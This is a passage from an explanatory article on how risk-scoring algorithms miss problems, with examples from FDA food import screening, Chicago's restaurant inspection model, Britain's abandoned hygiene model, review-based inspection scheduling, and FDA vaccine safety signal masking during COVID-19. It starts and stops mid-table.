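| Group | Flagged by | Share of all lines | Violations in 250 samples | Violations per 10,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Both | 5% | 40 | 80 |
| B | New model only | 5% | 25 | 50 |
| C | PREDICT only | 10% | 10 | 40 |
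| D | Neither | 80% | 5 | 160 |

Officers would find only 5 violations in group D, compared with 40 in group A. But group D represents so many more lines that it would contain almost half of all violations. The new model would catch 130 of the 330 violations, a sensitivity of 39%, and PREDICT would catch 36%. Using both would catch 52%.

Even this trial would have left a wide margin of error. With 5 violations in 250 samples, the true rate in group D could plausibly be from 0.7% to 4.6%, which puts the combined sensitivity between about 32% and 77%. The FDA also described group D as a control for "expert knowledge", which suggests officers may have picked those products using their own judgement. If so, group D would probably have a higher violation rate than a random sample, which would make the estimate of misses too high.

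The FDA doesn't appear to have published the results by group. In the later slides, it described only in words what happened when the models influenced sampling, saying that the results were consistent with the earlier ones or better and that "human knowledge helps". If the trial went ahead as planned, the agency already has the data to estimate how many violations both systems missed.

### Taiwan publishes its model's sensitivity

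Taiwan's food regulator has been more open about its screening model. *EL V.2 Model for Predicting Food Safety Risks at Taiwan Border* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a system in which seven models vote on whether officers should sample a batch. When the team chose the final version, its sensitivity was 23.2% on 2018 data.

They then tried it on 4,154 batches from 2019, before Taiwan used any such model, when inspectors still picked batches at random. It recommended sampling 318 of them, and 52 were in violation, a hit rate of 16.4%. The paper gives an F1 score of 21.6%, which implies a sensitivity of about 32%. The system would therefore have missed about two-thirds of the violations, though it would have caught the other third by sampling only 8% of the batches. Random inspection makes this a better test than the FDA's, but it is still imperfect because Taiwan samples importers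 more heavily after a violation.

The hit rate was much lower once the system was in use, between 4.4% and 6.4% a year from 2020 to 2022. That was still two to three times the 2.1% that random sampling achieved in 2019. Some of the increase over 2019 could come from changes in what Taiwan imported, especially since 2020 was the first year of the pandemic.

Wu and colleagues also set a 2% sampling rate for random checks to keep the model from fitting too closely to its own selections. The regulator could use the same samples to estimate each year how much unsafe food the model misses.

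### Did the FDA's models protect 13.6 million people?

The FDA reported in the later slides that officers had found 175 violative samples mainly because of its models' recommendations. The shipments they came from contained 68 million kilograms of food with a declared value of $7.3 million. The agency assumed half a kilogram per serving and a 10% illness rate, and concluded that 13.6 million people "did not get harmed".

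The multiplication is correct, but the inputs are inconsistent. If 68 million kilograms of food were worth $7.3 million, it would cost about 11 cents a kilogram, far too little for seafood, spices or cheese. Each violative sample would also represent an average of about 390 tonnes, or more than a dozen full shipping containers. The weight is probably wrong, because the value comes to about $42,000 per sample, a plausible price for a single container of food. At $5 a kilogram, $7.3 million worth of food would make about 290,000 people ill under the FDA's other assumptions. At $1 a kilogram, it would make about 1.5 million people ill.

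The 10% illness rate is also doubtful. The FDA gave no source for it, and it treats every violation alike, though salmonella in cheese and a trace of antibiotic in shrimp do very different kinds of harm. It also assumes that a failed sample makes the whole shipment dangerous and that cooking would not have killed the bacteria. The assumed serving of half a kilogram, however, lowers the estimate, because few people eat that much fish at once and smaller servings would expose more people.

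Officers would also have found some of these shipments without the models. The agency reported hit rates of two to five times the baseline, so the same number of ordinary samples would have found between 35 and 88 of the 175 violations. The models therefore caught roughly 90 to 140 extra shipments. This is a real benefit, and the estimate is easier to defend than the figure of 13.6 million people, but neither number measures how many contaminated shipments the models passed.

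### The lead in the applesauce

The best-documented recent failure of US food import controls came to light in 2023, when lead in cinnamon applesauce pouches from Ecuador poisoned children across the United States. The Examination, a global health newsroom, worked with *The New York Times* and *El Universo* to reconstruct how the pouches got past those controls.

The cinnamon came from Sri Lanka, and a mill in Ecuador ground it into powder. After two more sales it reached Austrofood, which mixed it into applesauce. The FDA's leading hypothesis, given in its *Post-Incident Response Activities*, is deliberate adulteration for profit. Someone had probably added lead chromate, a powder that fraudsters sometimes use to colour or bulk up spices.

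Each check was likely to catch lead only if someone had already thought of it. Austrofood tested neither the cinnamon nor the applesauce, and relied on a supplier's certificate that the cinnamon was virtually free of lead. Its safety plan did not list lead as a hazard. Private auditors typically look only for hazards that importers have already identified, and one gave Austrofood an A+ in December, while children were being poisoned. US inspectors last visited the company in 2019, when it wasn't exporting cinnamon products to the United States, and found nothing that needed fixing.

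The FDA could have tested the pouches when they arrived in Miami and Baltimore, but The Examination found no indication that anyone did. Inspectors were doing about half as many border tests as a decade earlier.

The FDA keeps PREDICT's scores confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the software rated the applesauce shipments as low-risk or flagged them and a reviewer let them through. A low score would not be surprising, given the clean inspection. The FDA's privacy assessment lists only firms involved in the import itself, such as manufacturers, importers and shippers, in the software's data, so the mill that ground the cinnamon may not have appeared there. The new toxic elements model was running in the background by then, but its predictions did not affect sampling. The case is therefore not a documented miss by either tool.

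A family in North Carolina discovered the poisoning. Routine blood tests in early summer showed raised lead levels in their two young children, and the levels doubled within weeks. The daughter's reached 24 micrograms per decilitre, nearly seven times the level at which US health authorities become concerned. Investigators searched the family's home and the children's day care without finding a source. Then the parents' tests came back normal, so they began to suspect the one food that only the children ate. State officials found extremely high levels of lead in the pouches, and Austrofood recalled millions of them in late October.

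By then, children in 44 states had eaten the applesauce. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that it had poisoned more than 400 infants and toddlers. The FDA had confirmed 90 cases by the end of January 2024, but it counted only complaints that were sent directly to it and included a blood test taken within three months of eating the applesauce.

The FDA then tested ground cinnamon from discount shops for lead and found enough to issue a public warning in March 2024. It added more brands to the warning between July and November after further testing, much of it by states. Nearly all cinnamon sold in the United States is imported, so most of these products had presumably gone through import screening at some stage. In June 2024, about eight months after the recall, the agency put Austrofood's cinnamon supplier on import alerts.

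## What happens when a model ranks restaurants and factories for inspection?

Unlike most imported food, restaurants and factories are usually inspected eventually. A model that ranks them therefore changes when inspectors arrive or how long they stay. A miss usually means that a dangerous kitchen waits too long for an inspection, or that a factory gets one that is too short.

Chicago is the best-studied example. Its Department of Public Health inspects more than 15,000 food businesses, most of them twice a year, and in 2015 it began using a model to help decide which to visit first. The city published the training data and code, so outsiders could examine the model in detail. *Hindsight Analysis of the Chicago Food Inspection Forecasting Model* (Kannan, Shapiro and Bilgic, 2019) was the first such outside analysis.

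### How Chicago scores a restaurant

The model predicts whether an inspector will cite a restaurant for at least one of 14 critical violations, such as keeping food at an unsafe temperature. It learned from 17,075 routine inspections between September 2011 and April 2014, and 14.1% of those produced a critical violation. It has 16 inputs:

- whether the last inspection found a critical violation, and whether it found a serious one (the next level down)
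- the time since the last inspection, and whether the business licence is more than four years old
- whether the business has a licence for alcohol or tobacco
- the day's high temperature
- recent burglaries, sanitation complaints and requests for new rubbish bins nearby
- six variables for groups of inspectors

The method is logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a coefficient, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

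log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + … + *b*₁₆*x*₁₆

Here *p* is the chance of a critical violation, the *x*s are the inputs and the *b*s are their coefficients. The fraction *p* / (1 − *p*) is the odds, and adding one to an input multiplies the odds by *e* to the power of its coefficient. A critical violation at the last inspection (coefficient 0.427) and an alcohol licence (0.411) each multiply the odds by about 1.5.

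### Did the model find violations earlier?

The city's evidence came from a simulation. Its analysts reordered 1,637 inspections from September and October 2014 by risk score, keeping the number of inspections per day the same. Restaurants with critical violations came up 7.4 days earlier on average than in reality, and 69% of them fell in the first half of the schedule, compared with about 50% in a random order. The results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 25 days, and some violations came up later than in reality.

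The simulation assumes that a restaurant with a violation in late October would also have had it in early September. Kannan and colleagues doubted this for some violations. In 8,783 inspections of 51 restaurant chains, they found that inspectors cited food temperature and storage problems more often in warmer months.

They also looked at what happened after the city started using the model. They reasoned that if inspectors were catching problems earlier, inspections prompted by complaints should find fewer of them. Instead, violations became more common in both routine and complaint inspections after January 2015. The mix of restaurants might have changed, or inspectors might have become stricter. City staff said the rise could be due to changes to the inspection programme after feedback from the state health department.

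So the city can't attribute the extra violations to the model. But the comparison doesn't show that the model failed either, because stricter inspectors would have raised both figures and could have hidden a real benefit.

### Strict inspectors and lenient ones

To protect inspectors' identities, the city sorted them into six groups by how readily they cited critical violations, and named the groups after colours. The middle column of the table below comes from a later study by Singh, Shah and colleagues (2021), *Fair Decision-Making for Food Inspections*, and covers only restaurants that more than one group had inspected.

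| Group | Inspections with a critical violation | Same, at shared restaurants | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purple | 40.6% | 40.2% | 1.555 |
| Blue | 26.5% | 25.2% | 0.950 |
| Orange | 13.6% | 15.1% | 0.202 |
| Green | 9.5% | 9.2% | −0.244 |
| Yellow | 5.8% | 6.7% | −0.697 |
| Brown | 2.4% | 2.5% | −1.306 |

The top and bottom coefficients differ by 2.861, so the predicted odds of a critical violation are about 17 times as high (*e* to the power 2.861) under the purple group as under the brown group. A restaurant with a 5% predicted chance under the brown group would have a 48% chance under the purple group, with everything else the same. Nothing else about a restaurant affects the prediction nearly as much. Critical and serious violations at the last inspection, an alcohol licence and a tobacco licence together multiply the odds by only 3.7.

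In the city's test data, the model put all 99 of the purple inspector group's restaurants among the first 234 visits. Inspectors cited 43 of them for critical violations. The model ranked the other 56 early mostly because of who their inspector was.

The table shows that the gap between groups barely changed when they visited the same places, so it probably isn't mostly due to purple inspectors having dirtier restaurants. Singh and colleagues also compared pairs of visits to the same restaurant. It was much more common for a purple inspector to find a violation and a brown one to find nothing than the reverse. Conditions can change between visits, but this is good evidence that most of the gap comes from the inspectors. Kannan and colleagues cite research on 167,574 restaurant inspections in Tennessee that also found large differences among 190 inspectors.

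Kannan and colleagues describe the inspector variables as identifying the group that last inspected the restaurant, while Singh and colleagues describe them as identifying the group doing the inspection. The second reading seems more likely, because more than one group inspected most restaurants over the four years, which should have weakened the effect of the previous inspector. On either reading, restaurants with lenient inspectors get low scores.

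The model therefore partly predicts which inspectors will write up a violation. Every restaurant in the data has an inspection result, but some of those results are wrong. This differs from the selective labels problem, in which some results are missing.

Suppose a city has 2,000 restaurants, half in the north and half in the south, and 200 in each half have a dangerous fault. Northern inspectors write up 80% of these faults and southern inspectors only 10%, so the city records 160 violations in the north and 20 in the south. A model trained on those records would put every northern restaurant first. The city would calculate that inspectors had caught 160 of 180 violations, or 89%, in the first half of the schedule. But they would have visited only 200 of the 400 dangerous restaurants, no more than they would expect to reach in a random order.

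Part of Chicago's 69% could be the same kind of illusion. Randomly checking low-scoring restaurants wouldn't reveal it either if the same lenient inspectors did the checks.

An inspector may have a low citation rate without overlooking problems. Singh and colleagues point out that inspectors have discretion, and some may help an owner fix a problem on the spot instead of citing it. Customers are then safer than the record suggests, but the city's data don't show whether an inspector with few citations fixes problems or misses them.

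### Who waits longer?

Chicago's inspectors tend to work in particular parts of the city. The purple group did 98% of its inspections in the centre, the North Side and the Far North Side. The brown group did 80% of its inspections in four areas to the west and southwest.

Singh and colleagues reran the city's simulation on 16 periods of 60 days and compared nine areas. Under the real schedule, inspectors found critical violations about equally quickly in all of them. Under the model's schedule, they found violations sooner than the model's average in four areas and later in five, including two where they were at least 10 days later. In the city's test, the model's average was about a week earlier than the real schedule's, so inspectors would have found violations in the two worst areas perhaps three or more days later than they did without the model.

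The delay is modest for any one restaurant, but it would fall on the same neighbourhoods every time. Singh and colleagues found only small differences by race and income, but their method assumed that people eat near home. The real effects may have been smaller than the simulated ones, because the simulation schedules inspections strictly by score, while the city's director of food protection also considers other information.

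Removing the inspector variables and retraining the model narrowed the gaps between inspector groups, but the purple group's restaurants still came first and the brown group's last. It also did not clearly help the neglected areas. The remaining inputs differ between neighbourhoods, so they carry some of the same information as the inspector variables. Three more elaborate retraining methods, which built fairness requirements into the model, also left substantial differences between areas.

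Changing how the city used the model worked better. One approach kept the trained model but set the inspector variables to zero when scoring restaurants. Another ranked each restaurant only against others with the same inspector group, which nearly eliminated the gaps. This second approach also fixed a practical problem in the original simulation, where purple inspectors would rush through their visits at the start while the others waited for work.

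Judged by the inspection records, these remedies make the model somewhat slower at finding violations. The true slowdown may be smaller, because Singh and colleagues suspect that part of the original gain was not real. But none of the remedies recovers the violations that lenient inspectors never wrote down. To find those, the city would have to send inspectors from different groups to the same restaurants at about the same time.

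### Why Britain dropped its hygiene model

The Food Standards Agency's model, which predicted hygiene ratings from 0 to 5, was meant to help local councils with a backlog of new businesses after the pandemic. These businesses had no inspection history, so the model relied on each one's type and location. The agency listed about 120 pieces of data, including opening hours and local demographics from the 2011 census.

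In a case study from June 2023, the Food Standards Agency said it had decided not to deploy the tool "owing to multiple reasons and competing priorities". It added that some of the people involved weren't ready for an AI tool and that they judged the accuracy of its predictions in different ways.

*Algorithm to suggest food inspections abandoned*, an article that draws on freedom-of-information requests, gives a fuller explanation. The trial cost £100,000 and involved 15 councils for six weeks in 2022. The agency had ethical concerns that data on demographics and types of food could bias the model against certain businesses. One of the model's data sources appears to have recorded whether a restaurant was Chinese, Asian, Middle Eastern or Indian. Many councils had also found their own ways to deal with the backlog.

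Such bias would be unfair to the businesses and could also lead inspectors to miss unsafe kitchens. If inspectors had marked some cuisines more harshly, the model would rank those restaurants first while unsafe kitchens elsewhere waited. Chicago left inspections prompted by complaints out of its training data because researchers elsewhere had found that people were more likely to report food poisoning from restaurants serving Asian food.

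The British design avoided one of Chicago's problems. Each council saw predictions only for businesses in its own area, so strict inspectors in one council could not push another council's restaurants down the list.

None of this shows how many unsafe kitchens the model would have missed. The agency's public record of the tool gives no error rates, and the agency republished that record in February 2024 without the pilot results it had said it would add.

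### Scheduling inspections from customer reviews

Models that rely on past inspections are bad at catching problems that began after the last inspection, such as a rat infestation. One way around this is to use evidence from customers. Chicago tried a system called FINDER, which used Google search and location data to identify restaurants whose visitors later looked up symptoms of food poisoning. Between November 2016 and March 2017, 52.3% of the 132 inspections it prompted found violations, compared with 22.7% of routine inspections, according to Kannan and colleagues. But FINDER could flag a restaurant only after people had fallen ill.

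Customer reviews may give an earlier warning, because people complain online about cockroaches even when they feel fine. Bhat, Zhu and Gupta (2026), in *Continuous Risk-Based Scheduling for Food Safety Inspection*, tested this idea in Santa Clara County, California. Their system gives each restaurant a score that changes whenever a new review arrives:

score = (100 − *S*) × *e*^(−0.01*t*) + *R*

*S* is the restaurant's last inspection score out of 100, *t* is the number of days since that inspection and *R* is the number of points from reviews posted since then. A restaurant that scored 82 starts with 18 points, which fall to 9 after 69 days. Oddly, this makes a restaurant look safer the longer it goes without an inspection, whereas a longer gap raises the predicted risk in Chicago's model.

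A language model classifies each review by whether it describes a safety risk. Reports of illness or pests add the most points. The system usually gives a lone review 30% of its normal weight so that one angry customer can't condemn a good restaurant. It makes exceptions for restaurants with poor records and for severe, convincing reports.

Bhat and colleagues first tested the system without reviews, on 7,953 inspections. Visiting the 30% of restaurants it ranked riskiest caught 49% of major violations, which is clearly better than picking 30% at random but still missed about half. They also report that the system found violations 69 days sooner on average than visiting restaurants in order of time since their last inspection. This comparison is rather generous to the system, because the older method visited every restaurant and caught 90% of violations, and the average presumably leaves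 out violations that the new method never found.

They then looked at eight restaurants that the county had closed because of vermin. Inspection history alone flagged none of them. With reviews, the system flagged seven, on average 117 days before the closure. The eighth had no reviews in the data after its last inspection.

Catching seven out of eight cases is consistent with a true sensitivity anywhere from about 47% to nearly 100%. That range is probably too optimistic, because Bhat and colleagues adjusted the system's settings on the same eight cases. They also report that an early version mistakenly counted reviews from before the last inspection. Fixing this cut one restaurant's warning time from 309 days to 209 and removed one apparent catch.

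The system also flagged two of six comparison restaurants that the county never closed. If both were false alarms, the hit rate would be seven out of nine, or 78%, but Bhat and colleagues decline to count them as errors. At one of the two, the score rose from 84 to 100 at an inspection soon after the worrying reviews. The owner might have cleaned up a real infestation before the inspector arrived, or there might never have been one.

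They are right to be cautious, and the same problem affects misses. A restaurant that the system didn't flag and the county didn't close might still have had rats. The 78% wouldn't apply to the whole county in any case, because closed restaurants are far rarer there than in the test.

Bhat and colleagues propose sending inspectors to some flagged restaurants and withholding other flags, then comparing what the inspectors find. This would be a good test of whether the flags are right. To count misses, the county would also need to inspect unflagged restaurants at random.

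### One-day inspections at the FDA

In April 2026, the FDA began testing one-day visits to facilities it considers low-risk. According to the FDA (2026), the pilot covers food, medical products and clinical research, and the agency chooses sites based on their products, past inspections and operations. Marty Makary, then the agency's commissioner, described the sites as facilities "that our AI is identifying as low risk", according to Bloomberg Law's *FDA Launches Pilot for Single Day Drug Facility Screenings* (2026).

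The agency has not disclosed which AI tool it uses, what data the tool relies on or where it sets the threshold for low risk, as Richardson and Snow (2026) note in *One Day at a Time*, a legal analysis of the pilot. The tool could be Elsa, the FDA's internal AI tool, which the agency had earlier promoted as a way to identify high-priority inspection targets, according to King & Spalding's *FDA's New Oversight Tool*. But finding the riskiest sites is a different task from finding safe ones, and the public documents don't make clear whether Elsa does both.

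Here a miss means the AI labels a facility with serious problems as low-risk, so the facility gets a shorter inspection than it needs. A full inspection of a drug factory covers at least four of six systems, such as production and laboratory controls, and even an abbreviated one covers at least two. The FDA hasn't said how much a one-day visit must cover. Inspectors can stay longer if they see something worrying, as they did at some of the first 46 or so sites. They found nothing that required action at most of those sites.

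A guest column in Bioprocess Online (2026) questions whether FDA staff can do one-day inspections well. The agency has cut its workforce by about 20% and plans to move inspectors back towards general work, but a one-day visit requires someone who can judge an unfamiliar factory within hours.

Makary argued that the pilot's shorter visits would let the FDA inspect more sites and so improve safety overall. This could be true even if each visit misses more. Suppose that 5% of sites have a serious problem, and that a five-day inspection finds 90% of them while a one-day visit finds 40%. In 500 days, inspectors could do 100 full inspections and find 4.5 problem sites on average, or 500 short ones and find 10. But the short visits would also wrongly clear 15 problem sites on average.

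Those clean results matter because the FDA plans to use the pilot's findings in its risk models, and past inspections already help determine which sites get short visits. If an inspector overlooks a problem during a short visit, the factory could therefore get another short visit.

The FDA says it is developing measures of the pilot's effectiveness, including how long visits last, how useful the findings are for targeting later inspections, and the escalation rate, which is presumably the share of visits that inspectors extend. If the escalation rate were high and the longer visits confirmed serious problems, the FDA would know that the AI was often wrong about which sites were low-risk, and could check whether the errors were concentrated in one type of facility. But a low rate has at least two explanations, as these invented figures show.

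| | AI chooses well | AI chooses badly |
|---|---|---|
| One-day visits | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Sites with a serious problem | 50 | 200 |
| Visits extended after inspectors see the problem | 40 | 40 |
| Escalation rate | 4% | 4% |
| Problem sites missed | 10 | 160 |

The FDA would see the same 4% in both cases, even though in the second, most of the problems are the kind that inspectors can't spot in a day. A falling rate would be just as ambiguous, since the AI might have improved or inspectors might have started to trust it and look less carefully.

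The FDA could tell these cases apart by giving full inspections to a random sample of the sites its AI had picked for short ones. If the full inspections found serious problems at 20% of sites and the short ones at only 4%, the agency would know that short inspections were missing most of the serious problems. It has not announced such a comparison.

The pilot was due to run until the fiscal year ended on 30 September 2026. The FDA doesn't appear to have published an escalation rate or any other results since then. The first 46 visits were also a tiny sample for an agency that says it carried out more than 17,000 inspections in fiscal 2025.

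## How do drug-safety algorithms miss signals, and did this happen with COVID-19 vaccines?

The FDA's main algorithm for spotting vaccine side effects almost certainly hid some statistical patterns in reports about COVID-19 vaccines, and FDA staff were worried about this by April 2021. There is much less evidence that it hid real harms. The clearest case is myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, which a better method might have flagged for one vaccine about three months before US officials announced the problem.

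Medicines regulators rely heavily on adverse event reports, in which a doctor, patient or manufacturer describes something bad that happened after someone took a product. US reports about vaccines go to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which the FDA runs with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). A report shows only that the event came after the vaccine, so the algorithm looks for safety signals, which are statistical patterns suggesting that a product may cause an event. A miss is a real side effect that triggers no alert.

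People report only a small share of side effects. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, reviewed 37 studies and found a median under-reporting rate of 94%. The rate varies a lot with how serious the event is and how much publicity the product gets, so that figure may not apply to COVID-19 vaccines. The database also leaves out everyone who took a product and had no side effects. Because of these gaps, the algorithms compare one product's reports with those for other products instead of trying to calculate how often a side effect occurs.

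### Two ways to compare reports

Suppose a product has 1,000 reports and 30 of them mention fainting, or 3%. Among 100,000 reports for all other products, 1,000 mention fainting, or 1%. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is 3% divided by 1%, or 3. In general, if *a* of a product's reports mention the event and *b* do not, while *c* of the other products' reports mention it and *d* do not, then

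PRR = [*a* / (*a* + *b*)] / [*c* / (*c* + *d*)]

Under-reporting doesn't change the ratio if it affects all products and events equally. If people failed to report nine out of ten events of every kind, the product would have 3 fainting reports in 100, other products would have 100 in 10,000, and the ratio would still be 3. But with only three reports, the difference could easily be a coincidence. The ratio falls if doctors don't suspect the product and so report its side effect less often than other events.

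The PRR is unreliable when counts are small, because a single report of a very rare event can produce a huge ratio. The FDA instead uses the Multi-item Gamma Poisson Shrinker (MGPS), which the statistician William DuMouchel described in 1999. It divides the observed number of reports, *N*, by the number expected, *E*, if the event made up the same share of the product's reports as it does of all reports in the database. It then moves this ratio towards the range typical of all product-event pairs, most of which show nothing unusual, and moves it further when there are fewer reports.

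A simplified version of the formula is

adjusted ratio = (*N* + *k*) / (*E* + *k*)

where *k* controls the strength of the pull. (The real method learns this from the data and uses a mixture of two gamma distributions, which is where part of its name comes from.) The table uses *k* = 2 and three invented examples with the same raw ratio.

| Observed reports | Expected reports | Raw ratio | Adjusted ratio | Lower bound |
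|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 6 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| 12 | 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| 300 | 50 | 6 | 5.8 | 5.3 |

The last column shows the value that the true ratio has a 95% chance of exceeding. The FDA's standard rule raises an alert when this lower bound is above 2, according to agency slides that the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations released. So the product in the top row would get no alert, even though it had six times as many reports as expected.

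This caution keeps staff from chasing coincidences, but it also delays alerts for rare side effects. The threshold can also miss increases in common events. If a vaccine increased reports of heart attacks by half, the ratio would settle near 1.5 and never trigger an alert, no matter how many reports came in. Because heart attacks are common and deadly, that increase could matter far more than a sixfold increase in a rare rash.

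The slides list other weaknesses. Staff code each report with standard medical terms, so one side effect can be split across several terms, none of which reaches the threshold alone. Publicity can also prompt extra reports. According to the slides, the absence of an alert does not confirm that a product is safe.

Researchers measure how much these methods miss by testing them on reference sets of known side effects and of events that a drug is thought not to cause. *Performance of Pharmacovigilance Signal-Detection Algorithms for the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System* (Harpaz and colleagues, 2013) used a set of 165 known effects and 234 drug-event pairs thought to be unrelated. Methods that adjusted for the influence of other products did better, and some kinds of event were harder to detect than others. A method's sensitivity on such a set depends heavily on the threshold, and it probably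 overstates how well the method would detect new side effects, since doctors are more likely to report effects they already know about. The test also covered drugs, not vaccines given in hundreds of millions of doses.

### How one product hides another's side effect

If a second product then adds 100,000 reports to the database, 5,000 of which mention fainting, the comparison group for the first product grows to 6,000 fainting reports in 200,000, or 3%. The first product still has 30 in 1,000, so its ratio falls from 3 to 1 and the signal disappears, although the product is as risky as before. Statisticians call this masking. An analyst can restore the ratio to 3 by removing the second product's reports from the comparison.

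*Masking Associated with Early COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Surveillance*, a 2021 manuscript released by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, provides a real example. DuMouchel wrote it with five colleagues at the software company Oracle and Ana Szarfman of the FDA. They analysed 466,401 VAERS reports from January 2015 to May 2021, of which 145,300 involved a COVID-19 vaccine.

Of the COVID-19 vaccine reports, 903 mentioned shingles. MGPS calculated an expected count of about 2,940, so the ratio of observed to expected reports was 0.31, as if the vaccines protected people from shingles. The expected count was so high mainly because many of the other shingles reports concerned a vaccine against shingles. When the team removed all reports involving that vaccine, the ratio rose to 1.12.

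They also tried a newer method, regression-adjusted GPS (RGPS), which doesn't require identifying the masking product in advance. For each event, it fits a logistic regression, the type of model Chicago uses for restaurants, to find which products and groups of patients are associated with the event. It then calculates how many reports the target product would have if it had no effect of its own, and applies the same kind of shrinkage as MGPS. For shingles, the expected count was 752 reports, which gave a ratio of 1.20.

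The FDA's set-up was more vulnerable than this example suggests, because it also adjusted for the year of each report. This is normally sensible, since reporting habits change over time. But in data that DuMouchel emailed to colleagues in April 2021, COVID-19 vaccines accounted for 33,929 of that year's 34,256 reports (99%), which left almost no other reports from 2021 to compare them with.

MGPS includes a product's own reports when it calculates the expected number, which limits how high the ratio of observed to expected reports can go. If a product accounts for a share *q* of all reports, its expected share of the reports of any event is also *q*. Even if it accounts for every report of an event, the ratio is only 1/*q*. For COVID-19 vaccines as a group, *q* was 0.99, so the ratio couldn't exceed 1.01, about half the level needed for an alert.

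Analyzing each brand separately helps only a little. In the manuscript's data, Moderna's vaccine accounted for 45.9% of COVID-19 vaccine reports, Pfizer's for 39.6% and Janssen's for 14.5%. If those were the only reports in a year, the ceilings would be about 2.2 for Moderna, 2.5 for Pfizer and 6.9 for Janssen. Moderna's vaccine could then trigger an alert only if it accounted for nearly every report of an event.

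Masking would be worst for a side effect that Moderna's and Pfizer's vaccines share, and they plausibly share some because both use mRNA. Even if nobody reported the event after any other vaccine, each brand's ratio would be only about 1.2. The ceilings on these ratios are approximate, since the FDA also adjusted for age and sex and had some reports from December 2020. They may still help explain why the FDA's released analyses contained as many as 163 signals for Janssen's vaccine, by the count in *Consequences of underestimated statistical safety signals, potential risks and suspected adverse reactions* (Wiseman, 2026).

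The FDA could have stopped adjusting for year, as DuMouchel suggested, so that older reports counted in the comparison. But symptoms of COVID-19, such as loss of smell, would then have looked like side effects of the vaccine, because people were catching the disease in 2021 but not in 2016. When DuMouchel sent new results a week later, he warned that COVID-19 symptoms were probably still mixed in, according to further emails from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

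### The dispute over Szarfman's analysis

Szarfman was a senior medical officer in the FDA's drug centre and had helped develop the agency's data mining system. According to *Opening Statement of Chairman Ron Johnson* (Johnson, 2026), on 1 March 2021 Szarfman warned officials in the separate vaccine centre about masking. On 26 March, Szarfman sent senior officials an analysis by DuMouchel with "49 examples of extreme masking". It included about 25 statistically significant signals that the FDA's system had not detected, among them sudden cardiac death, Bell's palsy (facial weakness) and pulmonary infarction (death of lung tissue, usually from a clot).

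Ron Johnson, a Republican, chairs the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, which published these findings in April 2026. The title of its majority staff report, *Unmasked* (2026), accuses Biden health officials of having "purposely turned a blind eye" to safety signals. The emails support part of this accusation, because they show that officials knew about masking, had an alternative and chose not to use it. Whether they did so to hide harms is a separate question.

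At first, some of the vaccine centre's staff wanted to learn more. One wrote in April that the team should consider different approaches and asked whether DuMouchel could become more involved. Craig Zinderman, a senior official there, admitted not understanding the idea of dropping the adjustment for year but forwarded it as possibly "worth considering". Later that month, when a colleague was tired of Szarfman calling them collaborators, Zinderman worried that asking Szarfman to stop sending results would be "a bigger problem".

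By 7 May, Zinderman was drafting exactly that request. The draft gives several reasons:

- Staff were already tracking a list of events of special interest, including heart attacks and clotting disorders, and comparing the numbers with normal background rates.
- Medical officers had read every serious report about the mRNA vaccines for the first couple of months, and were still doing so for Janssen's.
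- Many of Szarfman's alerts concerned events that staff were already investigating, so checking them took time without adding much.
- During such intense surveillance, the method should be standard and "road-tested". Changing its settings midway could make safety appear to worsen when it had not.

These are reasonable arguments against replacing the official method in the middle of a vaccination campaign, but weaker ones against also looking at a second method. The FDA could have kept MGPS for its official alerts and run RGPS in the background, as it later did with its food import models. Reading the extra alerts would have taken staff time, but staff could have started with serious events that weren't already on their list.

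The draft also relied on other monitoring systems, not all of which were ready when the vaccines arrived. A *New York Times* article of 12 February 2021, included in the released records, reported that one of them, BEST, was still in development and unlikely to analyse vaccine data for weeks or months. Another, the Vaccine Safety Datalink, used medical records from about 12 million patients and was well regarded, but experts considered it too small to give quick answers about rare events. By May the situation had improved. The draft mentions that heart attacks had "temporarily signaled" in monitoring based on population data, which led staff to review the VAERS reports more thoroughly.

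Narayan Nair, an FDA official, gave another reason in 2023. He said staff had discussed a new tool but thought it "problematic to use a brand new, possibly unvalidated tool" for vaccines under emergency authorisation. The tool, RGPS, wasn't quite brand new, since the manuscript cites a description of it from 2012 and Wiseman points out that it was available in the Oracle software the FDA already used. But it may still have lacked validation for a vaccination campaign of this size. Oracle also had a commercial interest in showing that its newer method worked better, although the manuscript declares no competing financial interests.

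Politics influenced at least one official's view of Szarfman's work. According to Johnson, Peter Marks, then head of the vaccine centre, complained to the head of the drug centre in September 2021 that the work had become "a major distraction" and could "create erroneous conflicts that feed in to anti-vaccination rhetoric". Marks said that Szarfman had been told to "cease and desist". Officials can legitimately worry that false alarms will frighten people away from a useful vaccine, but that worry could also make them too quick to dismiss a true alarm, which is a good reason to let someone else check the analysis.

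Other evidence of a cover-up is more ambiguous. The Office of Senator Ron Johnson's *PSI Chairman Johnson Releases Report* (2026) quotes a CDC official who guessed in 2022 that the CDC had asked the FDA to stop sending weekly data mining results "because of the FOIAs", meaning public records requests. Two months earlier, Nair had told colleagues that the FDA proposed ending the emails to save time, because it had been a while since any alert needed further evaluation, and that the FDA was still running the analysis. Both motives could have played a role, but nothing in these emails indicates that anyone stopped looking for signals.

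Democrats have mostly answered with a different accusation. Two weeks after the hearing, the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2026) published a letter from Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's senior Democrat. In it, Blumenthal accuses the Trump administration of suppressing evidence that vaccines are safe, including two FDA studies of COVID-19 vaccines that medical journals had already accepted. One found no new safety signals among Medicare patients aged 65 and over. The other, of privately insured people under 65, found no safety concerns beyond those officials had already acknowledged. The letter doesn't mention Szarfman or masking.

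Blocking those studies would be a serious problem, because they use medical records rather than voluntary reports and so avoid this kind of masking. But they cover vaccines given in 2023 and 2024, so they can't show whether the FDA missed something in early 2021. They also aren't independent of the agency, because FDA scientists wrote them.

### Did the FDA miss statistical signals?

Both the arithmetic and the FDA's own emails show that the agency's method could hide signals. It very probably did hide some, though estimates of how many depend on the method and threshold used.

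The DuMouchel manuscript counted how many events each method flagged for COVID-19 vaccines.

| Method | Events with a ratio above 2 | Events with a ratio above 5 |
|---|---|---|
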